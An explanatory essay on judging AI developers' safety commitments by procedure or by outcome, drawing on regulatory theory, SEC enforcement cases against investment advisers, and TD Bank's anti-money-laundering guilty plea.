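# Process standards and outcome standards for judging AI developers' safety commitments

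## Judging a safety promise by procedure or by result

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public safety commitments, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or to hold it back until certain safeguards work. A regulator, court or outside reviewer can judge whether a company kept such a commitment by checking whether it had sound procedures and followed them. They can also judge by the result, checking whether anyone came to harm or some measurement exceeded a limit. The two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. Officials who enforce compliance law, the rules on how companies must police themselves, mostly look at procedure.

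Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, publishes a one-sentence promise that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. A year later, a judge has to decide whether Larkfield behaved as it should. The judge could ask four questions.

1. Did a policy exist? Larkfield may have published its sentence and stopped there, with nobody in charge of testing and no document setting out which tests to run.
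2. Was the policy adequate? Adequacy means that the policy, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. If Larkfield's tests are forty textbook exercises, a low score is weak evidence about what a skilled criminal could do with the model.
3. Did Larkfield follow the policy? This is adherence. Perhaps it tested fifteen models and skipped the sixteenth, a small update that it was in a hurry to ship.
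4. Did harm occur? Someone may have used a Larkfield model to break into a hospital's network.

The two answers can easily differ. Larkfield's skipped test may have hurt nobody, while another company can run worthless tests on schedule and keep perfect records. A judge who asks only about adherence will fault Larkfield for the harmless omission and pass the company with the worthless tests. A judge who asks only about harm will fault neither company until an attack happens, and may then blame a company that did everything that could reasonably be asked of it, since even excellent tests, run on every model, might still have missed the trick that the hospital's attacker used.

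The promise is also incomplete, because Larkfield committed to testing but not to any particular response to the results. It could find that a model can break into banks unaided, release it the same day, and still have kept its promise.

### Rules on means, on results and on planning

Legal scholars were sorting rules this way well before there were AI developers to regulate. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classified regulation by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in. Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage and prescribes the means, such as a particular pollution control device. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage and sets a result while leaving the method open. Their example is a cap on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical. The article is mainly about a third type, which they named management-based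 regulation. It applies at the planning stage and requires companies to study their own hazards and write their own plans for controlling them.

For example, under food safety rules the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat or poultry plant must go through its production process step by step and identify the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. For each point, the plant sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a reading is outside the limit. The department publishes guides with examples, but the plant chooses the limits.

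Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether a government should leave companies to plan for their own risks depends on two conditions. If officials can cheaply measure the harm, or something that tracks it closely, they can set the results companies must achieve. If companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe the means. Where neither condition holds, the case for making companies plan is strong, because they know more about their own risks than any official does. But Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that knowing about a risk does not give a company a reason to spend money on it. Unless the regulator can make companies plan seriously and carry out their plans, they will probably not follow through on anything costly. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) seems to meet neither condition, because methods change within months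 and nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

A slightly different classification helps in judging safety promises. Under a process standard, the judge looks at the procedures a company adopted and followed, whatever happened afterwards. This includes rules on means and rules on planning. Under an outcome standard, the judge looks at the harm that occurred, or its measured rate. Coglianese and Lazer's performance-based category also includes rules about proxies for harm, such as a requirement that a product pass a safety test. These are better treated separately, as test limits. A test limit is a rule about the score on a set test, which is used as a proxy for harm in the world. Regulators usually call it a performance standard. If Larkfield promised never to release a model that solves more than a tenth of a fixed set of hacking problems, that would be a test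 limit. Larkfield could stay under the limit and criminals could still use its models for attacks, or it could exceed the limit without any attack following.

Process standards differ in which of the four questions they cover. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorized planner certify it, but does not require them to carry it out. The federal Environmental Protection Agency goes further with plants that handle dangerous substances. Its inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a plant has followed its risk management plan and whether the plan meets the agency's requirements, which is close to asking whether the plan is adequate. Meat plants face both a process standard and an outcome standard, because they can break the food safety rules either by having a deficient plan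 or by shipping contaminated food.

### Procedure as duty, defense and ground for leniency

Courts and agencies also give procedure different legal work to do, and a company's position changes a good deal with the role.

The chemical plant has a duty to follow its own plan, so an inspector who finds that it has ignored the plan has found a violation, even if nothing has ever leaked. Much of the European Union's AI Act works the same way. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that most obligations on organizations using high-risk AI systems are duties of care. Such an organization guarantees that it has monitoring in place but doesn't guarantee that no harm will follow.

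Procedure can instead be a defense, which matters only once something has gone wrong. Section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* makes a large organization guilty of an offense if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud intending to benefit it. Prosecutors need not show that any director knew. The organization has a defense if it proves that, at the time of the fraud, it had the prevention procedures that could reasonably be expected in the circumstances, or that it was not reasonable to expect any. A large company with no procedures commits no offense under this section unless someone connected with it commits such a fraud.

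The burden of proof makes this defense harder to use. Under the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the company must prove that its procedures were more likely than not reasonable. The guidance offers no safe harbor, so a company that follows it to the letter can still lose if it left an unusual risk in its business unaddressed, though a company that departs from it can still win. The court decides for itself, after the event, whether the procedures in place beforehand were reasonable.

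The third use is leniency. When a US federal court sentences a company, it uses the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the chapter of the federal sentencing guidelines that covers corporate defendants. The company has already been convicted by this stage, but its procedures affect the size of the fine. The court starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense and multiplies it by factors that depend on a culpability score. The score starts at 5 points. Involvement by managers can add up to 5, and obstruction of justice adds 3. If the crime occurred even though the company had an effective compliance program, the court subtracts 3.

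Section 8B2.1 of the guidelines requires an effective program to be "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced" so that it generally works to prevent and detect crime. "Reasonably designed", a phrase that recurs across compliance law, means that the procedures were fit to prevent the violations they address, judged from the time the company adopted them. The section lists seven minimum elements, among them written standards, a board that understands the program, training, auditing, a channel for reporting misconduct without fear of retaliation, and changes to the program after a crime is discovered. Under the section, failing to stop the crime in question does not necessarily make the program ineffective. Without that provision the credit would be nearly useless, because every company that seeks it has failed to stop a crime.

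Results can still be evidence of whether a company followed good procedures. A good program can fail once, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission's commentary treats a repeat of similar misconduct as grounds for doubting that the company took reasonable steps. A company can also lose all credit for its program if it unreasonably delays reporting the offense to the authorities or, with a narrow exception, if a senior executive took part in the crime or deliberately ignored it.

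In fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*, courts applied the fine guidelines to 36 organizations and found an effective program in only one. This figure doesn't show how rare good programs are among companies in general, because it covers only organizations that prosecutors chose to charge and that were convicted. A company with a strong program is presumably less likely to be charged or convicted.

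The legal effect of Larkfield's skipped test depends on the role testing plays. If testing is a legal duty, Larkfield is in breach on the day it releases the sixteenth model. If testing is a defense, the omission has no legal consequence unless an attack follows, and then Larkfield has to persuade a court that its procedures were reasonable anyway. If testing is a ground for leniency, Larkfield has already lost the case and is arguing about how much it must pay.

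Even rules that look like pure outcome standards tend to involve judgments about procedure. Under European data protection law, an organization handling personal data must achieve certain results, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. Reed and colleagues recount how the Dutch tax authority tested this after its automated scoring system had flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. Reed and colleagues also found that such rules are considerably less strict in practice. Regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often promise or imply gentler treatment for those who follow it. Heavy penalties for isolated failures are also hard to justify, because no system of internal controls can prevent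 every failure. Reed and colleagues see the resulting duty as something like "due diligence", stricter than ordinary reasonable care but well short of absolute.

### What a frontier safety policy contains

AI developers have set out their largest safety commitments in frontier safety policies, which are published documents explaining how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its document a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI calls its own a preparedness framework, and SB 53, a California law, uses the term frontier AI framework. Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow such a document. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

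The policies differ in detail but share a structure. The developer first names the categories of risk it will watch, typically help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. For each category it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. It then describes the safeguards, such as security against theft of the model or filters on what users can ask. The policy also specifies who decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether it can be released. Finally, the developer keeps the right to amend the document.

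The core of such a policy is an if-then rule, which supplies what Larkfield's promise lacked. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say a developer should pick one measurable indicator of risk and another of how well its safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level, and if the developer cannot achieve that, it must pause development or deployment. They say the developer should also explain why meeting the pair of levels keeps residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place, below the maximum it has said it will accept.

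Actual policies are much looser. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" that left them discretion, including over whether to pause. The researchers also found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. They scored only whether each commitment appeared in the document, so their study addresses just one of the four questions, existence. They did not grade the quality of the commitments or check whether the companies kept them.

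A single policy usually mixes different kinds of promises, which causes much of the difficulty in judging it. "We will test every model before release" is a promise about procedure. "We will not deploy a model above this score without stronger safeguards" combines a test limit with a promise about conduct. "We will keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level" is a promise about a result, and Homewood and colleagues describe keeping risk at that level as the main purpose of these policies. A judge can check the first promise against dated records, but for the last may have only the developer's own estimate to check.

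Even promises about procedure are hard to verify from outside. Anyone can confirm that a policy exists by reading it, and an expert can form some view of its adequacy from the text. But Homewood and colleagues note that customers and governments, and sometimes the company's own board, cannot see whether the company follows it. They propose a compliance review, in which an independent outsider checks whether the developer did what its policy commits it to do. They keep this separate from an adequacy review, since a developer could comply with an inadequate policy. One method they consider is to translate the policy into a list of specific controls and check each one. Larkfield's promise is so loose that a reviewer would first have to decide what counts as a test and what counts as a new model.

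## Investment advisers fined for weak procedures when no misuse was found

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has fined investment firms for poor procedures without finding the misconduct those procedures were meant to prevent. It relies on two provisions that apply to investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money.

Investment advisers often learn things about a company that the market doesn't know, and trading on this inside information can be illegal. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires an adviser to establish, maintain and enforce written procedures reasonably designed to prevent such misuse, taking into account the nature of its business. Insider trading itself violates other provisions, so an adviser can break section 204A without making an illegal trade.

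The SEC adopted Rule 206(4)-7 in December 2003, after discovering that some fund managers had let favored customers trade at the expense of other investors. The rule requires an adviser to adopt and implement written procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations of any part of the Act, to review at least once a year whether the procedures are adequate and working, and to put a chief compliance officer in charge of them. The SEC explained in the release that introduced the rule, *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, that inadequate procedures would be a violation in their own right, so that it could step in before clients were hurt. Some firms objected that it was unrealistic to aim to prevent, detect and correct every material violation. The SEC conceded that no procedures would prevent every violation but kept prevention as a key objective.

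The SEC did not prescribe what the procedures must contain, because advisers' businesses vary too much. It named ten topics that it expected an adviser to cover where relevant, such as protecting client assets from employees. It called the rule a performance standard because firms could choose their own methods, but the rule sets no measurable result for them to reach. In Coglianese and Lazer's classification, it is a rule on planning. The SEC also considered making advisers hire outside experts to check their compliance, much as Homewood and colleagues now propose for AI developers, but did not adopt the idea at that time. The 2003 requirements remain in force. According to the SEC's *Private Fund Advisers; Documentation of Registered Investment Adviser Compliance Reviews* (2024), a federal appeals court struck down only some later amendments.

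### Sound Point's insider trading policy

Sound Point Capital Management, a New York adviser managing about $38 billion, traded collateralized loan obligations, or CLOs. A CLO is a pool of corporate loans sold to investors in layers called tranches. Income from the loans goes to the senior tranches first. The lowest layer, the equity tranche, receives whatever is left and takes the first losses, so its value falls most when a borrower gets into trouble.

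Sound Point was also a lender, and lenders tend to learn early when a borrower is in trouble. The SEC's *In the Matter of Sound Point Capital Management, LP*, a settled order of August 26, 2024, describes one such case. (In a settled order, a company accepts an agency's findings and penalty without a trial.) Early in 2019, Sound Point joined a group of lenders to a media services company, which the SEC called Company A. By late June, some Sound Point staff knew that a major asset sale by Company A would probably fall through and that the company needed rescue financing. On July 30, a Sound Point manager asked the compliance department for permission to sell parts of two equity tranches that contained Company A's loans. The compliance department approved the sale, although it already knew about the rescue financing.

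The news came out the next day. Company A's loans lost more than half their value, and the tranches that Sound Point had just sold fell by about 11%, or $685,000. One of the two buyers threatened to sue, and Sound Point paid it the roughly $350,000 it demanded. The SEC didn't mention any payment to the other buyer.

Sound Point had an insider trading policy that barred the firm from trading a company's securities while holding inside information about that company, and the compliance department kept a list of off-limits companies. But the policy did not cover CLOs that contained the company's loans. Nothing required the compliance department to ask whether the news about Company A affected the tranches, and the SEC attributed the approval to this gap.

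After the July sale, Sound Point began checking trades in its own CLOs for the same problem, but it did not put the checks in writing until July 2022. It also traded CLOs that other firms managed, but it did not start checking those trades until April 2024, when the SEC was already investigating, and had no written procedure for them until June 2024.

The SEC found that Sound Point had violated section 204A and Rule 206(4)-7. It censured the firm and fined it $1.8 million, more than two and a half times the fall in the tranches' value. It called the violations willful, which here means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

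The SEC did not find that Sound Point had misused inside information, as the firm stressed in a statement to Bloomberg (2024). To prove misuse, the SEC would have had to show, among other things, that news about one borrower was important to the value of a tranche backed by many loans. On that point, it found only that Sound Point had failed to consider the question. A client note from the law firm WilmerHale, *SEC Sanctions CLO Manager for Inadequate Polices to Prevent Nonpublic Information Misuse* (2024), cites a 2020 order against Ares Management over similar failures, in which the SEC also did not allege misuse.

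Sound Point's buyers did lose money, though, at least for a time, so the firm's penalty was not for paperwork alone. The findings about other managers' CLOs come closer to a pure paperwork violation, because the SEC described no suspicious trade in those CLOs but still found the missing procedures to be a violation.

### Two Point's borrowed handbook

Two Point Capital Management was a much smaller New York adviser, with only a handful of employees. Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week that SEC staff found the problems during a 2021 examination of the firm. No suspicious trade had brought it to the SEC's attention.

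Since 2012, Two Point had used as its compliance manual an unaltered handbook that a professional association published for its members and exam candidates. ThinkAdvisor (2022) quoted the SEC's finding that the handbook never specifically mentioned the Advisers Act or the rules under it. Two Point also went about nine years without compliance training or an annual review, and it missed the deadline for a disclosure form. In a settled order of December 5, 2022, the SEC fined the firm $75,000 and its chief executive, John McGowan, who had also been chief compliance officer for most of that time, $25,000. Neither Nicodemus nor ThinkAdvisor reported that any client had lost money.

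The handbook was defective because nobody at Two Point had considered what could go wrong at the firm, even though the advice in it may have been good. An AI developer that published another company's frontier safety policy under its own name would have much the same problem.

### SFX and the theft of client money

Clients did lose money at SFX Financial Advisory Management Enterprises, which invested money and paid bills for wealthy people, mostly current and former professional athletes. Between 2006 and 2011 Brian Ourand, first its vice president and then its president, stole at least $670,000 from three clients, partly by writing checks to himself. A client's complaint that his credit card had stopped working exposed the theft. SFX and its chief compliance officer, Eugene Mason, promptly investigated, and the firm dismissed Ourand and reported him to the criminal authorities.

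The SEC nevertheless fined SFX $150,000 and Mason $25,000. Its order *In the Matter of SFX Financial Advisory Management Enterprises, Inc* (2015) found that the firm's procedures were not reasonably designed to stop a person who authorized payments from evading a second person's review, and that Ourand had "thus" been able to evade it. The SEC did not explain what design would have been good enough, and the theft itself may have been its main evidence of bad design. Bloomberg Law's *The Controversy Over Compliance Officer Liability* (2015) likewise describes the SEC's theory as a judgment made "upon reflection".

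That reading is only partly fair. The SEC also pointed out that Ourand and others at SFX had full power to sign on clients' bank accounts, a danger that anyone could have spotted before the first check. Its remaining findings concern things SFX failed to do, whether or not anyone stole:

- SFX's own policy called for a review of cash flows in client accounts, but the firm did not carry it out effectively for the accounts it used to pay bills.
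- SFX stated in a regulatory filing that senior management reviewed those accounts several times a week. In fact nobody except Ourand reviewed the ones he controlled.
- SFX skipped its annual compliance review in 2011, while it was busy investigating the theft.

SEC Commissioner Daniel Gallagher voted against the settlement. He also opposed a settlement with BlackRock, which had failed to disclose that one of its fund managers had founded an energy company while running energy funds. In his statement, reprinted in full in BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Commissioner Gallagher Rages Against The Dying Light In Two Dissents* (2015), he mainly objected to penalizing compliance officers personally. He argued that the rule places the duty on the firm, but that the SEC was moving toward strict liability for the officers, meaning liability without fault. He feared that officers would protect themselves by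 writing thinner procedures with fewer duties.

Firms have the same incentive. The SEC could charge SFX with neglecting its cash flow review because SFX had written one into its policy. Bloomberg Law advised compliance officers to repeal any procedure their firm was not following. A firm that takes this advice improves its record of following its own procedures but may leave its clients less safe.

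Gallagher also complained about the rule itself. He called it "not a model of clarity" and wrote that the SEC had issued no guidance on complying with it in eleven years, and that firms could therefore learn what the rule required only by reading enforcement actions. The 2003 release gave advisers a list of topics, but they couldn't tell from it how much review of outgoing payments is enough.

Two of his colleagues replied in public. Aguilar (2015), in *The Role of Chief Compliance Officers Must be Supported*, gave his own view as a commissioner that the fear was unwarranted. In eleven years the SEC had brought only eight cases against people who worked solely as compliance officers, five of them under Rule 206(4)-7, and he considered the conduct in those cases egregious. He thought competent officers who acted in good faith had nothing to fear. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that the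 agency did not second-guess good-faith judgments and acted only when someone crossed "a clear line". Bloomberg Law observed that she had not said where the line was. Aguilar's count is decent evidence that such cases were rare, but it doesn't help an officer who wants to know in advance whether a particular procedure is adequate.

That August, an SEC administrative judge showed some sympathy for Gallagher's view in the case of Judy Wolf, a compliance officer who had wrongly cleared a colleague of insider trading and later altered the record of her review. The judge found the SEC's charges proven but imposed no penalty, largely because Wolf worked in compliance. He wrote that whenever a violation comes to light, investigators naturally ask why the compliance staff did not catch it.

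### Written, tailored, carried out and reviewed

Together, the orders suggest that an adviser must have written procedures that fit its actual business, carry them out, and review them regularly. An adviser can violate these requirements without causing harm, though harm may prompt an investigation.

Sound Point checked trades in its own CLOs for three years without a written procedure. The checks may have worked well, and the SEC described no bad trade from that period, but the firm was in violation throughout. One reason to require a written procedure is that an examiner who arrives years later can compare the firm's conduct with it, while an unwritten habit can change or lapse without leaving a trace.

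Sound Point and Two Point both had procedures that did not fit their businesses. Two Point's manual was not tailored to any particular adviser. Sound Point's policy suited a firm that traded ordinary securities, but Sound Point was also a lender that traded pools of loans. When the SEC (2024) announced the Sound Point penalty, one of its enforcement chiefs said that managers with several lines of business must consider how they might obtain inside information and then write procedures for those risks. Fit is easier to judge than adequacy, because a regulator can notice that a policy omits a whole line of business without deciding whether the procedures for the other lines would keep risk acceptably low.

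A firm also has to follow its written policies. InvestmentNews' *SEC fines advisors $150K for contracts contradicting their compliance manuals* describes a more recent settlement with an adviser called FamilyWealth and a related firm, whose client contracts conflicted with their own manuals. Under the manuals, certain clauses had to comply with the Advisers Act, according to Akin's *Hedge Clauses in Focus*, and the SEC treated the conflict as a failure to implement the procedures. McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement* notes that the SEC did not contend that any client had been misled. But the contracts themselves also broke the Act, so the firms would have been in violation regardless of what was in their manuals.

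Advisers must review their procedures at least once a year. In 2003, the SEC advised firms to consider extra reviews after a serious compliance problem or a change in their business. SFX instead skipped its annual review during a scandal.

### What a settled order is worth as law

No court ruled on the SEC's findings against Sound Point or SFX. Both firms agreed to their orders without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC noted in each order that the findings bind no other person or company. Another adviser with procedures just like Sound Point's could still argue in court that they were reasonable.

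Few firms want to have that argument. Gallagher pointed out that an investigation can damage reputations long before it ends, and Bloomberg Law reported in 2015 that the SEC was winning over 90% of cases before its own judges, compared with less than 69% in federal court. A settled order is therefore good evidence of what the SEC will charge and what a firm will pay to end the case, but much weaker evidence of what the law requires.

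In December 2024, the SEC sued the adviser Silver Point over its procedures for handling inside information that it gained by sitting on creditors' committees (*Silver Point Capital, L.P*, 2024). Dean and Burton, in an article on the website of the law firm Weil, call this the first litigated case to rest on section 204A alone. The law firm Seward & Kissel explains that, because Silver Point had a policy on information barriers, the SEC would have had to argue that the policy was badly designed because it left an outside lawyer beyond the firm's internal controls. That lawyer had since died, and much of the evidence had been in his hands. The SEC dropped the suit within four months (Steele, 2025, *SEC Drops Suit Against Silver Point Over Atty Info Access*), so the court did not rule on section 204A.

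Courts do not have to follow the earlier settlements, so Dean and Burton's claim that they are "still good law" is too strong if "law" means binding precedent. The settlements are also an unreliable guide to what the SEC will do next, because its priorities change. Willkie's *Recent SEC Enforcement Cases Against Chief Compliance Officers* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the SEC had repeatedly said it would concentrate on fraud and move away from rule violations that harm no investor, though it was still bringing cases against compliance officers.

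All this supports the complaint that the enforcer decides what "reasonable" means after the event. Peirce (2020), another SEC commissioner, made a similar complaint five years after Gallagher. She said that people seeking guidance on compliance officers' liability still had to go back to a 2015 speech by an enforcement director.

The complaint matters more for some defects than for others. An adviser could tell without an enforcement action that an exam handbook is not a compliance manual, and Sound Point could have found the gap in its policy by listing its own businesses. The difficult case is a firm that has a violation even though it wrote procedures suited to its business, followed them and reviewed them. The SEC must then decide how much more the firm should have done, when it already knows exactly where the procedures failed. Experiments on hindsight suggest that such knowledge makes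 a failure look more predictable than it was. A federal appeals court has also ruled that a Federal Trade Commission order requiring "reasonable" safeguards can be too vague to enforce.

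## TD Bank and the test of a working anti-money-laundering program

US banks have much the same duty as the investment advisers that the SEC fined, but a bank that willfully neglects it commits a crime. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires every bank to run a program that guards against customers moving criminal proceeds to hide where the money came from. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in its case against TD Bank, the program needs at least five parts: internal policies and controls, a person responsible for daily compliance, staff training, independent testing, and procedures for understanding who the customers are and what they normally do.

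Much of the program's work is reporting. A bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and name the person who conducted them. It must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more that it has reason to suspect are linked to crime. Large banks search for these with software rules, each describing a warning sign, such as unusually large cash deposits by a business. A transaction that fits a rule sets off an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate further or file a report.

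A bank can meet this duty and still have criminals among its customers, because it sees only their transactions and launderers try to look like ordinary customers. A limit on laundering would also be hard to enforce, because nobody knows how much a bank has missed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that FinCEN has conceded that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Regulators therefore require a reasonably designed program, and the criminal offense also concerns the program. Under the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) with TD Bank, prosecutors had to show that the defendant was a financial institution and that it willfully failed to establish, implement and maintain an adequate program, but not that any money had been laundered.

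### A program that looked adequate on paper

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, belongs to Canada's Toronto-Dominion. On October 10, 2024, it pleaded guilty to conspiring to neglect its anti-money-laundering program, file inaccurate cash reports and launder money. Its US holding company pleaded guilty to causing the failures in the program and the reports. The facts behind these pleas are more firmly established than the SEC's findings against Sound Point or SFX, because TD Bank and its holding company admitted them and accepted that prosecutors could have proved them at trial. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives more detail, but TD Bank neither admitted nor denied the findings that go beyond its plea.

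The bank had a compliance officer with relevant credentials, written policies and some of the necessary controls. The Department of Justice acknowledged that elements of the program "appeared adequate on paper". But the bank's software did not monitor most transactions. The department's fuller account shows that between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of transactions by number (14.6 billion) and 74% by value (about $18.3 trillion) went unmonitored. The department's press release, republished as the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), mistakenly gives $18.3 trillion as the value of 92% of transaction volume.

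The software skipped most checks and nearly all domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, the network that carries payroll deposits and bill payments. The $18.3 trillion is the total value of the transactions the bank failed to monitor. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, so the figure gives little indication of how much criminals moved.

A narrower gap probably helped the launderers more. In 2011 the bank switched off several rules that flagged large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate and restore them, but it left them off until late 2022. The Department of Justice found that two laundering networks passed hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank in that time without setting off the alerts.

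Even where TD Bank had a monitoring rule, the rule could be useless. The bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017. Three years later it added Zelle payments to two rules for wire transfers, which set off an alert when transfers reached roughly $10,000 over five days. But the bank capped a customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 over thirty days, so hardly anyone could trigger the rules. Executives nevertheless told a regulator in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle. The rules did cover Zelle, so the claim would satisfy a reviewer working from a checklist. An AI developer could pass the same kind of review with a test for dangerous abilities that no model could fail.

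Independent testing should have caught such problems. But FinCEN found that when the bank's auditors tested its process for assessing laundering risk, they checked whether controls existed, not whether staff were using them properly.

### A flat budget and ten years of warnings

Senior executives expected every department to keep its costs level from year to year, a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". According to the Department of Justice, the bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. Two executives who ran the program boasted in their self-assessments of staying within the flat budget. In 2019 one of them wrote to a superior about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance. That August, managers looking for savings postponed a project to develop new rules, and the bank never completed it.

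New rules cost money mainly because staff have to review the alerts they produce. The Department of Justice found that the bank added no rules from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN says the bank added a dozen between 2013 and 2015, so the two agencies differ slightly on when the freeze began. Both say the bank's motive was to keep down the cost of reviewing alerts.

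The bank could not keep up even with the alerts it had. According to FinCEN, it had a backlog of more than 70,000 in 2018. When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the global head of the program responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank was also slow to process requests from compliance staff to drop customers. Its policy allowed 35 days for each request, but nearly 1,000 took longer in 2018, and until about the summer of 2019 a single employee reviewed all the requests for retail accounts. Customers awaiting a decision received more than $5 billion between 2018 and 2021. These delays broke TD Bank's own policy, whereas the policy that left out the clearinghouse was inadequate even if everyone followed it.

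Regulators, internal auditors and employees had all pointed out weaknesses in the bank's program. In 2013, FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's federal supervisor, fined it a combined $37.5 million over an earlier failure to report suspicious activity. That year the OCC also told the bank to write procedures for updating its rules. In 2020 the bank's internal auditors found that it still had no procedure for introducing new rules. Employees proposed monitoring clearinghouse transfers in 2012, 2019 and 2020, and managers rejected the proposal each time. In a 2021 chat, a manager in the program answered "Easy target" when a colleague asked what "the bad guys" thought of the bank.

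These warnings matter legally because the offense requires willfulness. They also remove most of the hindsight problem that troubled the SEC's critics. TD Bank's own staff, auditors and consultants had put the defects in writing years earlier, so nobody had to infer from the laundering what a reasonable bank would have noticed.

### What the laundering added

Three networks laundered about $671 million through TD Bank. The largest, run by Da Ying Sze, moved about $474 million, much of it in cash that he carried to the counter and deposited in other people's accounts. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. One store manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL". During 2020, the bank's compliance officer received reports that repeatedly flagged the network's accounts. She was the only recipient, but she did not read them carefully because she assumed that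 other executives were receiving them too.

A second network, posing as a jewelry business, moved about $123 million through shell companies. The third sent money to Colombia by depositing it in US accounts and withdrawing it from Colombian cash machines. Five bank employees helped, often for a fee, and the accounts they opened carried about $39 million. The three sums add up to about $35 million less than the Department of Justice's total, perhaps because the last one covers only those accounts.

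The laundering had less effect on the criminal penalty than the headlines suggested. The two plea agreements, one with the bank and one with its holding company (Department of Justice, *United States v. TD Bank US Holding Company*, 2024), divide a total of about $1.89 billion as follows.

| Part of the criminal penalty | Amount | How the parties calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for the inadequate program | $1,434.5 million | $500,000 a day from January 1, 2014 to October 30, 2023, plus $723,098 in profit, less discounts |
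| Forfeiture for inaccurate cash reports | $412.9 million | The cash covered by 564 reports that left out Sze's name |
| Forfeiture for the laundering conspiracy | $39.6 million | The money that went to Colombia with employees' help |

The fine is based on the number of days in the period. At $500,000 a day, 3,590 days come to $1.795 billion. Adding the profit, taking off 20% for partial cooperation and remediation, and subtracting about $2 million under a program that rewards companies for withholding or reclaiming bonuses gives exactly the agreed fine. The amount laundered is not part of the calculation. The daily charge also starts four years before January 2018, the earliest date the Department of Justice gives for the Sze network's $474 million.

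The federal sentencing guidelines put more weight on the money involved and would have produced a much smaller fine. Their range, based mainly on the value of the misreported cash, was $300 million to $600 million. The Department of Justice and the holding company agreed on more than twice the upper figure.

The laundering still affected the case. It was the basis for the conspiracy charge against the bank, since a company is liable for crimes its employees commit on its behalf, and for the forfeiture. Prosecutors also cited the sums laundered as evidence of how serious the program's failure was, and FinCEN found that the failure had caused "actual and material harm" to the financial system. The laundering may also explain why there was a criminal case at all. Regulators had known about parts of the problem since 2013 without forcing the bank to fix it, and a bank with the same gaps but no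 known launderers might well have received another private warning.

Fortune (2024) put the combined penalties at $3.1 billion. NYU Compliance & Enforcement gives FinCEN's share as $1.3 billion, and the OCC (2024) imposed $450 million and a limit on the bank's growth. The agencies' announced penalties add up to more than $3.1 billion because some payments counted toward two agencies' penalties. The Justice Department, for example, credited $123.5 million that the bank's parent group paid to the Federal Reserve.

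### Filing reports to be safe

TD Bank's reports were often late or missing. A bank that fears the same punishment can turn to defensive filing, which means reporting transactions it doesn't really believe are criminal so that nobody can later accuse it of staying silent. The legal standard encourages this because, after an arrest, an investigator can find a reason for suspicion in almost any odd transaction. Examiners can also count late and missing reports much more easily than they can tell whether a report helped anyone.

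The TD Bank case is good evidence that banks have an incentive to file needless reports, though it cannot show how common the practice is. FinCEN counted more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports that the bank had filed late, and required a consultant to review old transactions for reports the bank should have filed. A needless report carries no comparable risk and takes only some staff time.

The Sze reports show why a high reporting rate can mislead. The bank eventually filed reports on over 70% of his network's transactions, but FinCEN found that the bank had named Sze as a subject in only six of them, which covered less than a tenth of the illicit activity he conducted at the bank. Most of the reports would have been little help to an investigator trying to find him.

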